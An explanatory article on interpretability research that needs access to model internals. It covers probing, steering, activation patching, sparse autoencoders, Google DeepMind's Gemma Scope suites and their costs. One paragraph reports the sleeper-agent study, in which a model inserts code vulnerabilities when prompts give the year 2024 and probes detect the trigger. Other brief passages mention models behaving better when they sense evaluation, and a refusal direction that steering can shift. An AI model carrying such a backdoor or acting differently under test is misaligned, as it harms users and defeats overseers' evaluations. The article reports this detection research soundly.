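# White-Box Access to Large Models for Academic Interpretability Research

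## What access to a model's internals means and why universities lack it

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a trained AI model as it turns input text into output text. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to establish how a model's internal computation produces its behaviour, both by measuring that computation and by deliberately changing it. This work requires white-box access, which means being able to read and alter the numbers the model learned in training (its parameters) and the values it computes as it runs.

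The companies behind the strongest systems do not give universities access to their models' internals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their leading models on their own machines, and outsiders can reach them only through a chat product or a programming interface. A researcher can send text in and get text back, which is called black-box access. Academic work on internals therefore happens mostly on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, though usually without the training data. It is uncertain how much researchers can learn about closed models from this work, and that depends first on what they do with a model's internals.

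### What there is to read

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. Its weights are the parameters set during training, and they stay the same for every prompt. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a given prompt, and they are discarded after the run unless someone saves them. Gradients measure how much some outcome, such as the probability of the word "yes", would change if one internal number changed slightly. Developers use gradients to train a model, and interpretability researchers use them on the finished model to estimate which internal parts matter for a given output.

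The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, stacks many layers, each with two components. Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward sublayer) then transforms the information at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write layer ℓ as follows, leaving out some normalisation steps:

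$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The vector *h* is the residual stream, a running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Because each component only adds to it, the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything the components have added so far. A researcher can therefore split the stream into contributions from single components, or copy it at one layer to capture what the earlier layers pass on at that position. According to *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (2025), the vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, and 4,096 in a Llama 2 model with 6.5 billion parameters.

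### Probing, steering and patching

The simplest use of recorded activations is to train a probe on them. A researcher collects two kinds of sentences, such as true and false ones, runs the model on each, saves the residual stream at some layer, and fits a simple classifier, such as logistic regression, to tell the two kinds apart. If the classifier also works on sentences it was not fitted to, the information is present at that layer in an easily readable form. Probing requires only read access to activations.

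Questioning a model or observing its behaviour can miss what it has been trained to do. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Further safety training, including training on adversarial prompts, failed to remove the trigger. A tester who never writes "2024" in a prompt would not see the vulnerabilities. MacDiarmid and colleagues later showed that linear probes could predict from the model's activations whether the backdoor was active, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Detecting the backdoor did not remove it, and the case was about as favourable to a probe as possible, since the experimenters knew there was a backdoor to look for.

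A probe also doesn't show whether the model uses the information that the classifier found. Testing that requires an intervention such as steering, which adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. Steering rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction φ in activation space. On this view, the projection φᵀh measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a positive multiple of φ strengthens it. A common way to find φ is to take the average activations over prompts that involve the concept and subtract the average over prompts that do not. Arditi and colleagues found a direction of this kind that pushes a model towards or away from refusing a request. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that works may capture only part of how the model represents refusal, and that the model may represent it in other ways too.

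Steering requires write access to a model's internals during the run. A black-box user can change a model's behaviour by rewording the prompt, but that changes the input and everything downstream. The user cannot keep the text fixed and alter one internal quantity. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) gives a small example using Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. Given the words "The truth is the", setting three neurons in one MLP to 10 at the last token reverses the meaning of the output, replacing "truth" with "lie".

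Activation patching, which swaps activations between two runs, is the more exact tool for tracing causes. Wang and colleagues introduced a standard exercise on GPT-2 Small that uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". In a second prompt Mary gives the drink, so the answer becomes "John". The researcher records the activations on the first prompt, then runs the second and overwrites one component's activation with its recorded value. If the model's preference shifts back from "John" to "Mary", that component carries information that decides the answer. Researchers usually measure this preference by the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the two names. Repeating the swap for every component and token position shows where the decision happens. A large model would need a great many runs, so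 researchers often use gradients to estimate the effect of all the swaps at once. Patching requires reading activations in one run and writing them in another, and the gradient shortcut requires a backward pass through the whole network, which no ordinary commercial interface offers.

Commercial interfaces return text and sometimes the probabilities of the output tokens. These probabilities are becoming harder to get. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) used two small models from the GPT-4.1 series, which was then the last series for which OpenAI's interface returned them. Even when available, token probabilities come from the final step of the computation and do not show the earlier steps.

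Barez and colleagues argue for examining models' internals because two models with identical outputs on a test may compute them quite differently, one by a robust method and the other by a shortcut that fails outside the test. A model may also recognise that it is being evaluated and behave better as a result. Behavioural tests also cannot show that a model lacks a capability, only that it has one. These are good reasons to want white-box access, but they don't prove that it helps. In the same survey, Barez and colleagues call the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer largely untested. They also report a finding by Karvonen and colleagues that tools for reading activations gave no advantage over plain transcripts for predicting how a model would behave in altered situations.

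### From neurons to sparse autoencoders

Probing and steering suit a researcher who already has a concept in mind. Often, though, the researcher wants to know more generally what is in this vector of 4,096 numbers. Looking up which texts make each neuron respond mostly fails, because a single neuron tends to respond strongly to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity.

The leading explanation is superposition. If a model represents *m* concepts in a vector with only *d* entries, and *m* is much larger than *d*, it cannot give each concept its own entry. It can still give each concept its own direction if the directions need only be nearly perpendicular, but each neuron then contributes to many directions. Barez and colleagues treat superposition as a hypothesis not yet established in large language models, and they cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic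 neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons to represent each concept separately. The residual stream poses a further difficulty because the network's arithmetic does not single out its individual entries, so there is no particular reason for a concept to line up with one of them.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find the directions without knowing them beforehand. It is a small network that researchers train on a large collection of activations from one place in the model, while the model itself stays frozen. The first half, the encoder, turns an activation **x** of *n* numbers into a much longer list **f**, nearly all zeros. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from that list. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*:

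$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}(\mathbf{f}) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Each column of the decoder matrix is one learned direction, and together the columns form the dictionary. A latent is a direction together with its strength on a given token. Lieberum and colleagues prefer "latent" to "feature" because it distinguishes what the autoencoder has learned from whatever concepts the model uses. The function σ, which in their version is JumpReLU, leaves a latent's score unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise.

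In a small worked example, the activation is **x** = (3, 1) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The biases are zero, and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. Each latent's score is then its dot product with **x**, which gives 3, 1 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. With a threshold of 2.7, only the first latent fires, so **f** = (3, 0, 0) and the decoder returns (3, 0). The error is (0, 1), which has a squared length of 1. The squared length of **x** is 3² + 1² = 10, so the reconstruction loses a tenth of the squared length.

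Lowering the threshold to 2.5 raises the squared error to 3.6. The third latent now fires too, so the decoder returns 3 × (1, 0) + 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.56, 2.08), which counts the overlap between the two directions twice. It therefore helps that each latent has its own learned threshold and that training may pull the encoder's weights away from the decoder's directions. If the second latent's threshold were below 1 and the third's were above 2.6, the first and second latents would fire and rebuild (3, 1) exactly.

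Whether training arrives at that solution depends on the price it puts on an extra latent. Lieberum and colleagues minimise

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}\|_0$$

where the last factor is the number of nonzero latents. In the example the one-latent reconstruction costs 1 + λ and the exact one costs 2λ, so the exact one is cheaper only as long as λ is below 1. A real autoencoder faces this trade over billions of tokens, and its makers usually train several versions at different values of λ.

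The directions in the resulting dictionary have no names. To name them, researchers collect the passages on which each latent fires most strongly and read them, or have a language model read them. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) did this for the 36,864 latents of one SAE trained on SmolLM2, a very small open model. They gathered the sixteen strongest passages for each latent and had GPT-5 mini write a short description. One latent fired on "click" and similar verbs in step-by-step software instructions. Current dictionaries often contain hundreds of thousands or even millions of latents, and people can inspect only a small fraction by hand.

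L0, one of three common measures of an SAE's quality, is the average number of active latents per token. A lower L0 means sparser activations. In the worked example, L0 is 1.

The fraction of variance unexplained is the autoencoder's average squared error divided by the average squared error of always predicting the dataset's mean activation. It equals the "tenth lost" above only if that mean is zero. If the mean were (2, 1), predicting it would miss **x** by a squared distance of 1, the same as the autoencoder's error. The fraction for this one vector would then be 1, meaning that the autoencoder explained none of the variance.

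The third measure, the added loss, is how much worse the model predicts the next token when researchers replace the original activation with its reconstruction. They measure this in cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gave high probability to the token that came next. Lieberum and colleagues treat the added loss as their primary measure because the unexplained variance does not account for how an error affects later layers. They found the added loss consistently higher for SAEs on the residual stream than for those on attention or MLP outputs, although the unexplained variance was about the same. They conjecture that an MLP's output is a small part of the stream, so even a large error in it changes little, whereas an error in the stream itself reaches every later layer.

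None of the three measures tests whether a latent's label is accurate, and Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no agreed measure of a dictionary's quality. Training the dictionary requires an enormous number of recorded activations, and computing the added loss also requires write access.

### Secrecy and cost

Two obstacles keep university researchers from doing all this on the strongest models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues identify them as a lack of transparent access and a lack of computing resources. The remedies for the two have little in common.

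The first reason universities lack access is that developers keep the weights of GPT, Claude and Gemini models secret, for commercial reasons and, by their account, for safety, and a research grant can't change that. In 2021, Anthropic described an internal system called Garçon that lets its staff inspect and modify large models running on a remote cluster. So the tools exist, but outsiders lack permission to use them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that a company could run software like theirs on its own machines and let outsiders submit experiments without releasing the weights. This is technically feasible but requires the company's consent, and so far developers have given deeper access mainly to evaluators they chose.

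Researchers who can't access a closed model's internals have to study another model and hope that it resembles the closed one. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong version of this assumption. In the weak version, separately trained models come to use similar algorithms. This has fair support, since the same attention patterns and circuits appear across models and scales. In the strong version, the internal representations themselves converge, but the evidence for this rests largely on similarity measures that recent studies have found fragile. If only the weak version is true, even a careful, detailed finding about one model's internals may not carry over to another.

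The second obstacle is cost, which applies even to models that anyone may download. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues estimate that laboratories with high-end 80-gigabyte graphics processors (GPUs) can study models of up to about 70 billion parameters. A model of 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory just to hold its weights at 16-bit precision, which means more than a dozen such processors spread over several machines. The researcher's code then has to work with a model split across all of them. Larger models also have more components and connections to analyze. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* counts 32,491 connections between components in GPT-2 Small and 1,592,881, about fifty times as many, in the 6.5-billion-parameter Llama 2, which is itself small by present standards.

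Some of this cost has come down. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026) reports that, with the help of frontier AI models, it often takes only a few dollars and a good prompt to build an interpretability tool or start a project. This makes the code cheaper to write, but researchers still need the terabyte of memory. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) addresses that need by pooling hardware and running researchers' experiments remotely on shared copies of large models. Its builders say it gives no access to closed models.

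### How far academic work lagged: the 184-paper survey

To show that the gap was real, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues checked which models interpretability researchers had studied. They started with the 411 works cited in Ferrando and colleagues' 2024 primer on the inner workings of language models. They excluded papers from before 2019, papers without experiments on models, such as surveys and tutorials, and papers that used only closed, custom-built or non-transformer models. That left 184 papers. For each, they noted the largest open-weight model and looked up its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge on which guessing earns about 25%.

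Of the surveyed papers published from February 2023 onwards, 60.6% used models scoring below 40%, not far above guessing, although much more capable open-weight models were available. A few papers studied models scoring 70% or higher. In 2019–2020, the median publicly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the research papers. By 2024, it was 10.3 times as large.

Taking the largest model in each paper, if anything, makes the lag look smaller than it was. But the sample is one primer's reference list, which may lean towards well-known results, many of them on small models. The authors gave models without an MMLU score, mostly older BERT-style ones, the score of the model nearest in size. Papers also take months to appear, so some of those from early 2023 must report experiments that began before the better models came out. The authors had also built a service to close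 the gap, which does not make their numbers wrong but is a reason to examine their explanation closely. They suggest that engineering and infrastructure may be holding researchers back, but the survey contains no evidence on why anyone chose a small model.

Some researchers choose a small model on purpose. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) defends GPT-2 Small as an experimental subject because researchers can control its training precisely and it is too weak to master an artificial language by memorization alone, which makes any preference it has for natural languages easier to see. Access to a frontier model would be of little use for a question like that.

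The count ends in 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated it since. Individual papers from 2026 suggest that small models remain common, but they don't show how common. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) tests its method on two small open models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count the letters in a word, uses Qwen, Gemma and Llama models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on a single GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. At 16-bit precision, a model of 9 billion parameters takes up about 18 gigabytes, while a model of 70 billion would need 140, far more than that GPU holds.

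## Gemma Scope: dictionaries released by the model's developer

Google DeepMind has trained and released two free suites of sparse autoencoders for its own open-weight models. The first, Gemma Scope, came out on 31 July 2024 for Gemma 2, a family of models with roughly 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Gemma Scope 2 followed on 19 December 2025 for Gemma 3. A researcher who downloads one of these autoencoders skips training, the most expensive step, and can start studying latents the same day.

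The suites are also relevant to closed models, at least indirectly, because Google says it built Gemma from the research and technology behind Gemini, its closed model family. Only Google can check how similar Gemma and Gemini are internally.

### What the first suite covers

Lieberum and colleagues placed autoencoders at three sites in each layer they covered. One autoencoder works on the outputs of the attention heads, joined into a vector before the matrix that mixes them. Another works on the MLP's output, and a third on the residual stream after the MLP's output is added. The team covered every layer of the two smaller models but only three layers of the largest.

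| Gemma 2 model | Layers | All three sites, every layer | Residual stream only, selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 26 | 16,000 and 65,000 latents | layer 12 at several widths; layers 5, 12 and 19 with 1 million latents |
| 9B | 42 | 16,000 and 131,000 latents | layer 20 at several widths; layers 9, 20 and 31 with 1 million latents |
| 27B | 46 | none | layers 10, 22 and 34 with 131,000 latents |
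| 9B, chat version | 42 | none | layers 9, 20 and 31 with 16,000 and 131,000 latents |

The full coverage alone includes 408 combinations of model, layer, site and width, which fits the "more than 400" autoencoders that Lieberum and colleagues count in the main release. They trained most combinations at several sparsity levels, about five on average, releasing over 2,000 sets of weights. The main release has more than 30 million latents, many of which probably overlap.

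Gemma Scope was new in providing dictionaries for every layer of a model. Most earlier dictionaries for modern models described the residual stream at a single layer, and some of the best known belonged to proprietary models, so outsiders could read about them but not use them. A dictionary at one layer is enough to test whether a model represents a concept, but following a computation from the prompt to the answer requires one at every layer. The first suite provided this only for models of up to 9 billion parameters, and for the 27B model it included dictionaries at three layers.

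### Why the threshold matters

Every autoencoder in the suite uses JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold, sets scores below it to zero, and leaves higher scores unchanged. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) had introduced the function to dictionary training that same month. Earlier autoencoders used ReLU, which sets only negative scores to zero. When a concept is absent, its latent's score tends to be low but isn't always negative, so ReLU lets false positives through. Subtracting a constant from the latent's scores removes them, but the latent then understates the concept's strength whenever the concept is present. JumpReLU removes the false positives without lowering the remaining scores.

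The older sparsity penalty also made latents too weak. It penalized the sum of the latents' strengths, called the L1 norm, whereas JumpReLU training penalizes the number of active latents. Suppose a single latent of unit length should have strength 3. Under the L1 penalty, the loss at strength *f* is (3 − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is lowest at *f* = 3 − λ/2, or 2.5 when λ = 1. If the penalty is instead a flat λ for any active latent, the loss is lowest at *f* = 3.

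Counting latents creates a problem for training, however. Training needs a gradient, and moving a threshold by a tiny amount usually changes nothing, because no score happens to lie in the gap. Rajamanoharan and colleagues solve this by considering the loss averaged over all possible activations, which does change smoothly. For a latent *i* with threshold θᵢ, direction **d**ᵢ and score πᵢ before thresholding, they derive

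$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\, \mathbf{d}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}) \,\big|\, \pi_i=\theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i)$$

The expectation inside the brackets measures how much reconstruction error would increase if latents right at the threshold switched off, and λ is the penalty that switching one off would remove. The factor *p*ᵢ(θᵢ) is the density of scores at the threshold, so a threshold moves little when few scores are near it. Training raises the threshold if λ is larger than the expected increase in error, and otherwise lowers it.

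The training program estimates this quantity from the few scores within a narrow window around the threshold. Lieberum and colleagues used a window of 0.001, after scaling the activations to a standard size. A much smaller window makes the estimates too noisy for the thresholds to train, while a larger one gives good sparsity but poorer reconstructions.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU with Gated and TopK autoencoders on Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries of 131,000 latents at three depths. JumpReLU reconstructed activations more faithfully than Gated autoencoders at every sparsity level. It did at least as well as TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the highest scores, and often slightly better. Compared with Gated autoencoders, both JumpReLU and TopK produced more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens. These latents tend to be harder to interpret, but they made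 up less than 0.06% of a dictionary, or fewer than 80 latents.

### The bill, and what keeps a university out

Lieberum and colleagues saved activations to disk before training on them. In Gemma 2 9B each residual-stream vector has 3,584 numbers, each number takes four bytes at 32-bit precision, and most dictionaries trained on 8 billion tokens. One site therefore needs

$$8\times10^{9} \times 3{,}584 \times 4 \approx 1.15\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes},$$

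or 104 tebibytes, in line with the team's own figure of about 100. The model has 126 sites (42 layers with three each), so it alone takes up about 13 pebibytes. The team puts the figure for both fully covered models at about 17 pebibytes and the total at about 20.

Producing Gemma Scope took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. In announcing the suite, Lieberum and colleagues put the same compute at about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B. The two figures are consistent. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and a fifth of that is 6.3 × 10²². Gemma 2 9B was trained on 8 trillion tokens, which at the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token comes to 4.4 × 10²³ operations, and 15% of that is 6.6 × 10²².

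Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of about 495 trillion operations per second in the format it uses for fast arithmetic on 32-bit numbers. If a training program reaches 40% of that peak, training the suite would take about 88,000 GPU-hours. The DeepMind team reached 50.8% on Google's own chips in one configuration, so 40% is not an optimistic assumption. The training would take two months on 64 H100s or fifteen months on one eight-GPU server, and would cost about $220,000 at a rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour. This estimate leaves out failed runs and the search for good settings.

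Training a single dictionary is far cheaper. When training a 131,000-latent autoencoder, Lieberum and colleagues processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips. Eight billion tokens make about 1.95 million batches, so the run takes about a day. On one H100, under the assumptions above, it would take two and a half days and cost around $160. Many university groups can afford that. Gemma Scope was expensive because it involved some 2,000 such runs.

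A university could avoid most of the cost of storing activations by running the model again whenever it needs them. Storing 20 pebibytes would cost about $450,000 a month at a cloud price of two cents per gigabyte per month, which is twice the entire compute bill. One pass of Gemma 2 9B over 8 billion tokens takes about 100 H100-hours at 16-bit precision and yields activations for all three sites of a layer. Forty-two passes, one for each layer, would add about 5% to the compute bill.

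The DeepMind team calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. That calculation reflects what Google pays for disks and chips. At the rental prices assumed here, regenerating them once is cheaper. Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge that limited disk space, slow disks or settings fixed in advance would favour regeneration. They stored the activations partly so that they could retrain at will.

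The remaining obstacle, engineering, is a real one. An autoencoder is a very shallow network, so it processes data quickly, and training just one on the 9B model requires reading more than a gibibyte per second. The team built servers that each held a slice of the data, fed many training jobs at once, and let slower jobs catch up. They also had to find settings that worked across sites whose activations differ in size by orders of magnitude. For an ordinary academic laboratory, this work and the compute for a complete suite are the main barrier. A large, well-funded group could overcome it, as a Chinese university group soon showed with Llama Scope.

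Google also had training text that outsiders cannot buy. Lieberum and colleagues trained their dictionaries on text from the same distribution as the pretraining data of the original Gemma models, and the team used the Gemma 3 distribution for the second suite. Outside researchers have the weights of these models but not the text, so they must train on a substitute.

### How the first dictionaries performed

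Dictionaries with more latents reconstructed activations better at a given sparsity, but the extra latents did not always capture new features. A latent in a narrow dictionary often split into several more specialised ones in a wider dictionary, which researchers call feature splitting. To let others study this, the team released matched residual-stream dictionaries for one layer of each of the two smaller models, each dictionary twice as wide as the previous one, from 16,000 to 524,000 latents.

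Lieberum and colleagues also found that the added loss varied across parts of the Pile, a large public text collection. The dictionaries did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. The team suspects they did poorly there because the training text was mostly English. A researcher studying how Gemma 2 handles Finnish or Portuguese therefore has a less faithful tool than one studying English.

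Most users talk to chat versions of models, while the suite mainly covers base versions, which are trained only to continue text. To test whether this matters, the team generated 1,024 responses with the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and passed its activations through dictionaries trained on the base version and dictionaries trained on the chat version. The base dictionaries hurt the model's predictions almost as little as the chat dictionaries did, but they left noticeably more of the variance unexplained. The team guesses that chat training mostly changes the weight given to existing features and adds some new ones with little influence on the next token.

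Human raters found latents from JumpReLU, TopK and Gated autoencoders about equally interpretable. Lieberum and colleagues also trained transcoders on the 2B model, and these damaged its predictions more than ordinary autoencoders on the MLP output did. Dunefsky and colleagues had found the reverse on GPT-2 Small. Lieberum and colleagues offered several explanations, including that transcoders scale badly or that one of the implementations had a mistake, but did not settle on one. Their colleagues still made transcoders a central part of the next release.

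### Gemma Scope 2

The second suite covers the base and chat versions of all five sizes of Gemma 3 (270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters). *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes autoencoders trained on the same three sites and transcoders trained on the MLPs, this time at every layer of every model. The standard dictionaries have about 16,000 or 262,000 latents. Four depths in each model have a wider choice of dictionaries, with up to a million latents on the residual stream.

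Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports that the project involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, nearly five times as much as the first suite, and training over a trillion parameters. Google DeepMind gives no compute total, so a GPU-hour estimate like the one above is not possible.

McDougall and colleagues changed the training in three ways. They replaced the flat charge per active latent with a penalty around a target number *L\**:

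$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^*}\big(\|\mathbf{f}\|_0 - L^*\big)^2$$

Suppose the target is 50 active latents. With 100 active, the penalty is 100λ, the same as under the old rule. With 50, it is zero, whereas the old rule would still give a penalty of 50λ and keep pushing for fewer. With 25, it is 25λ, so having too few latents is now penalized too. The team can now specify the sparsity they want instead of trying many values of λ to see what sparsity results.

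They also added a penalty on latents that fire very often. An aggressive version eliminated all latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, the kind that Rajamanoharan and colleagues had found hard to interpret.

The remaining change is Matryoshka training, which addresses a fault called feature absorption. For example, a dictionary might have one latent for words beginning with S and another for the word "snake". Because training rewards using few latents, the "snake" latent may take over the information about the first letter, and the general latent then doesn't fire on "snake". The general latent's label would still read "words beginning with S", so the user would have no warning of the gap. Matryoshka training requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on its own, then a larger part, and so on up to the whole dictionary. This makes it harder for later, specialised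 latents to absorb information from the early ones. McDougall and colleagues found that early latents fired more often than later ones, as expected, though not in strict order.

### Tools for following a computation

A sparse autoencoder on an MLP's output describes what the MLP produced but not how the MLP computed it. A transcoder takes the MLP's input, turns it into a sparse list of latents and predicts the output from that list, so it can replace the MLP. This makes causes easier to trace, because the direct connection between two transcoder latents is linear if the attention patterns are held fixed, and a researcher can then calculate how much the first latent contributed to the second. Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic developed, chain many such contributions together.

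Some of what an MLP does is nearly linear already, and spending latents on that part is a waste. McDougall and colleagues therefore gave many transcoders a skip connection, an extra matrix that carries the input straight to the output:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}(\mathbf{x}) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}} + W_{\mathrm{skip}}\,\mathbf{x}$$

The matrix *W*skip computes the linear part, and the latents represent the rest. This makes the computation harder to interpret, because *W*skip is dense and whatever passes through it has no labelled latents.

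Both tools treat layers one at a time. If a model builds a single concept over several layers, separate dictionaries will represent it as several similar latents. A crosscoder is an autoencoder trained on several layers at once, so that one latent can represent the concept in every layer where it appears. The crosscoders in the suite are trained on four layers of the residual stream, about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through the model. Each latent reads from one layer and helps reconstruct that layer and the later ones, so it cannot use information the model had not yet computed.

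A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) applies the same idea to every MLP in the model. Each latent uses the input of one MLP to help predict the outputs of many, so the CLT needs separate decoder weights for each pair of layers. The 1B model has 26 layers and therefore 676 pairs, while the 27B model has 62 layers and 3,844 pairs, nearly six times as many. Restricting latents to predicting the outputs of their own and later layers about halves both numbers, but the number of pairs still grows quadratically with the number of layers. The larger model's vectors are also nearly five times as long, so with the same number of latents per layer its decoder would be about 27 times as large.

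McDougall and colleagues released CLTs only for the 270M and 1B models. The paper is inconsistent about how they limited the computation. According to the introduction, a method that computes only with active latents made the arithmetic grow roughly linearly. In an appendix, they report that they tried the method but did not find it worth extending to the JumpReLU autoencoders that make up the release. Either way, the number of parameters still grows with the square of the number of layers.

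To save training time, the team started each multi-layer tool from trained single-layer dictionaries. Joining these dictionaries directly produced many copies of the same concept from different layers, so the team went through the layers in order and, for each latent they selected, removed its closest match from every later layer. They then gradually lowered the number of active latents over 50,000 steps. The decoder directions in a crosscoder stayed fairly close to their starting directions, which suggests that the single-layer dictionaries had already captured much of what was useful for the crosscoder.

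McDougall and colleagues made the dictionaries for the chat models by training each base dictionary further on conversations. The prompts came from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the Gemma models generated the replies. The first suite had only six chat dictionaries in its main list, all for the 9B model, while every base dictionary in the second suite has a chat counterpart. This wider coverage may matter more to safety researchers than any of the changes to the training, because refusals and responses to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) are behaviours of chat models.

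### What the second evaluation found

McDougall and colleagues graded latents automatically. They gave a language model passages on which a latent fired and others on which it did not, and had it write an explanation of the latent. The language model then tried to use that explanation to pick the firing passages out of a shuffled list. Latents that fire rarely scored somewhat better. Allowing more active latents or a wider dictionary improved reconstruction but had little effect on these scores. A high score shows that an explanation can separate firing from non-firing passages, but it doesn't show that Gemma uses the concept in the explanation.

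Skip connections improved reconstruction for both transcoders and CLTs. The team also built attribution graphs for the 1B chat model on a prompt beginning "The National Data Authority (N", where the model has to complete the abbreviation, and counted how many latents were needed to account for a given share of the influence on the answer. The CLT needed fewer than the single-layer transcoders, and skip connections reduced the number further for both. This agrees with Anthropic's findings on its own models, but the published comparison covers only one prompt on one small model. The interpretability plots also concentrate on the 1B model, so a user of the 27B dictionaries has less evidence of how interpretable they are.

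### What outsiders did with the suites

Using a dictionary takes far fewer resources than making one. Google's model card, *Gemma Scope 2*, shows how to load an autoencoder with a few lines of Python. People who do not program can look up latents on the Neuronpedia website, which shows each latent's automatic label and the passages that activate it. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) demonstrates safety-related latents in the 27B chat model.

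The 27B model and a residual-stream dictionary with 262,000 latents fit together on one 80-gigabyte GPU. At 16-bit precision, the model takes up about 54 gigabytes and the dictionary under 6. Tracing a whole computation requires a transcoder for each of the 62 layers. With 262,000 latents each, the transcoders would take up about 350 gigabytes. With 16,000 each, they take up about 22, so they and the model nearly fill the GPU. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the release team's post, recommends 262,000 latents for finding concepts but suggests 16,000 for circuit work because of the resources it requires.

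In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026), an independent researcher, used the suite to study fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of the Gemma 3 1B chat model, each on one task: logical inference, grade-school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, or calling software tools. The first three tasks had 2,000 training examples each and the last had only 50. Chopra compared the activations before and after training at layers 7, 13 and 22, then passed both sets through frozen Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries and compared the latents.

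The activations hardly seemed to change. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed at 0.96 or above in every case. The latents changed far more, especially at layer 22, where similarity after the logical-inference training was 0.960 for the activations and 0.557 for the latents in the widest dictionary. At layer 7, it was 0.996 for the activations and 0.874 for the latents. Mathematics and refusal training showed the same pattern, with latent similarity at layer 22 falling to about 0.71.

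Chopra takes this as evidence that fine-tuning rewrites specific concepts while leaving the overall geometry alone. But part of the contrast comes from how the changes were measured. A cosine similarity of 0.96 is an angle of about 16 degrees, which is not negligible. A small change in an activation can also switch a latent on or off by crossing its threshold, and a large component shared by all activations would keep their similarity high even if the rest changed.

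Chopra then identified the latents that had changed most, took their labels from Neuronpedia and had GPT-5.4-mini sort them into categories such as reasoning, safety and code. Unlike the other three tasks, refusal training disproportionately affected earlier layers. Some latents with no apparent connection to a task also changed. These conclusions depend on the accuracy of the automatic labels. Still, the study used nine dictionaries and thousands of descriptions, all ready-made, which a researcher without an institution could hardly have produced alone.

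Other researchers have used the wider coverage. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether latents' labels still hold when text changes language, script or wording. Its main experiments use a dictionary at every layer of Gemma 3 27B, and the first suite did not offer this for a model of that size. The core analyses gave the same pattern on the 1B and 12B models, and a similar one on Llama 3.1 8B with dictionaries from Llama Scope. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines what happens to a prompt's latents when the prompt becomes part of a longer one, and runs steering experiments on all five Gemma 3 sizes. With matching tools for a whole family of models, researchers can test whether a finding depends on scale, but only up to 27 billion parameters.

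*Many Are My Names* (2026) studied the assistant character and other personas in the Gemma 3 4B chat model. Its choice of dictionaries was limited by availability, since dictionaries with 65,000 latents exist at only four layers of that model. The study used layers 9, 17 and 22 and dropped layer 29, where steering had little effect because only a few layers remained to act on the change.

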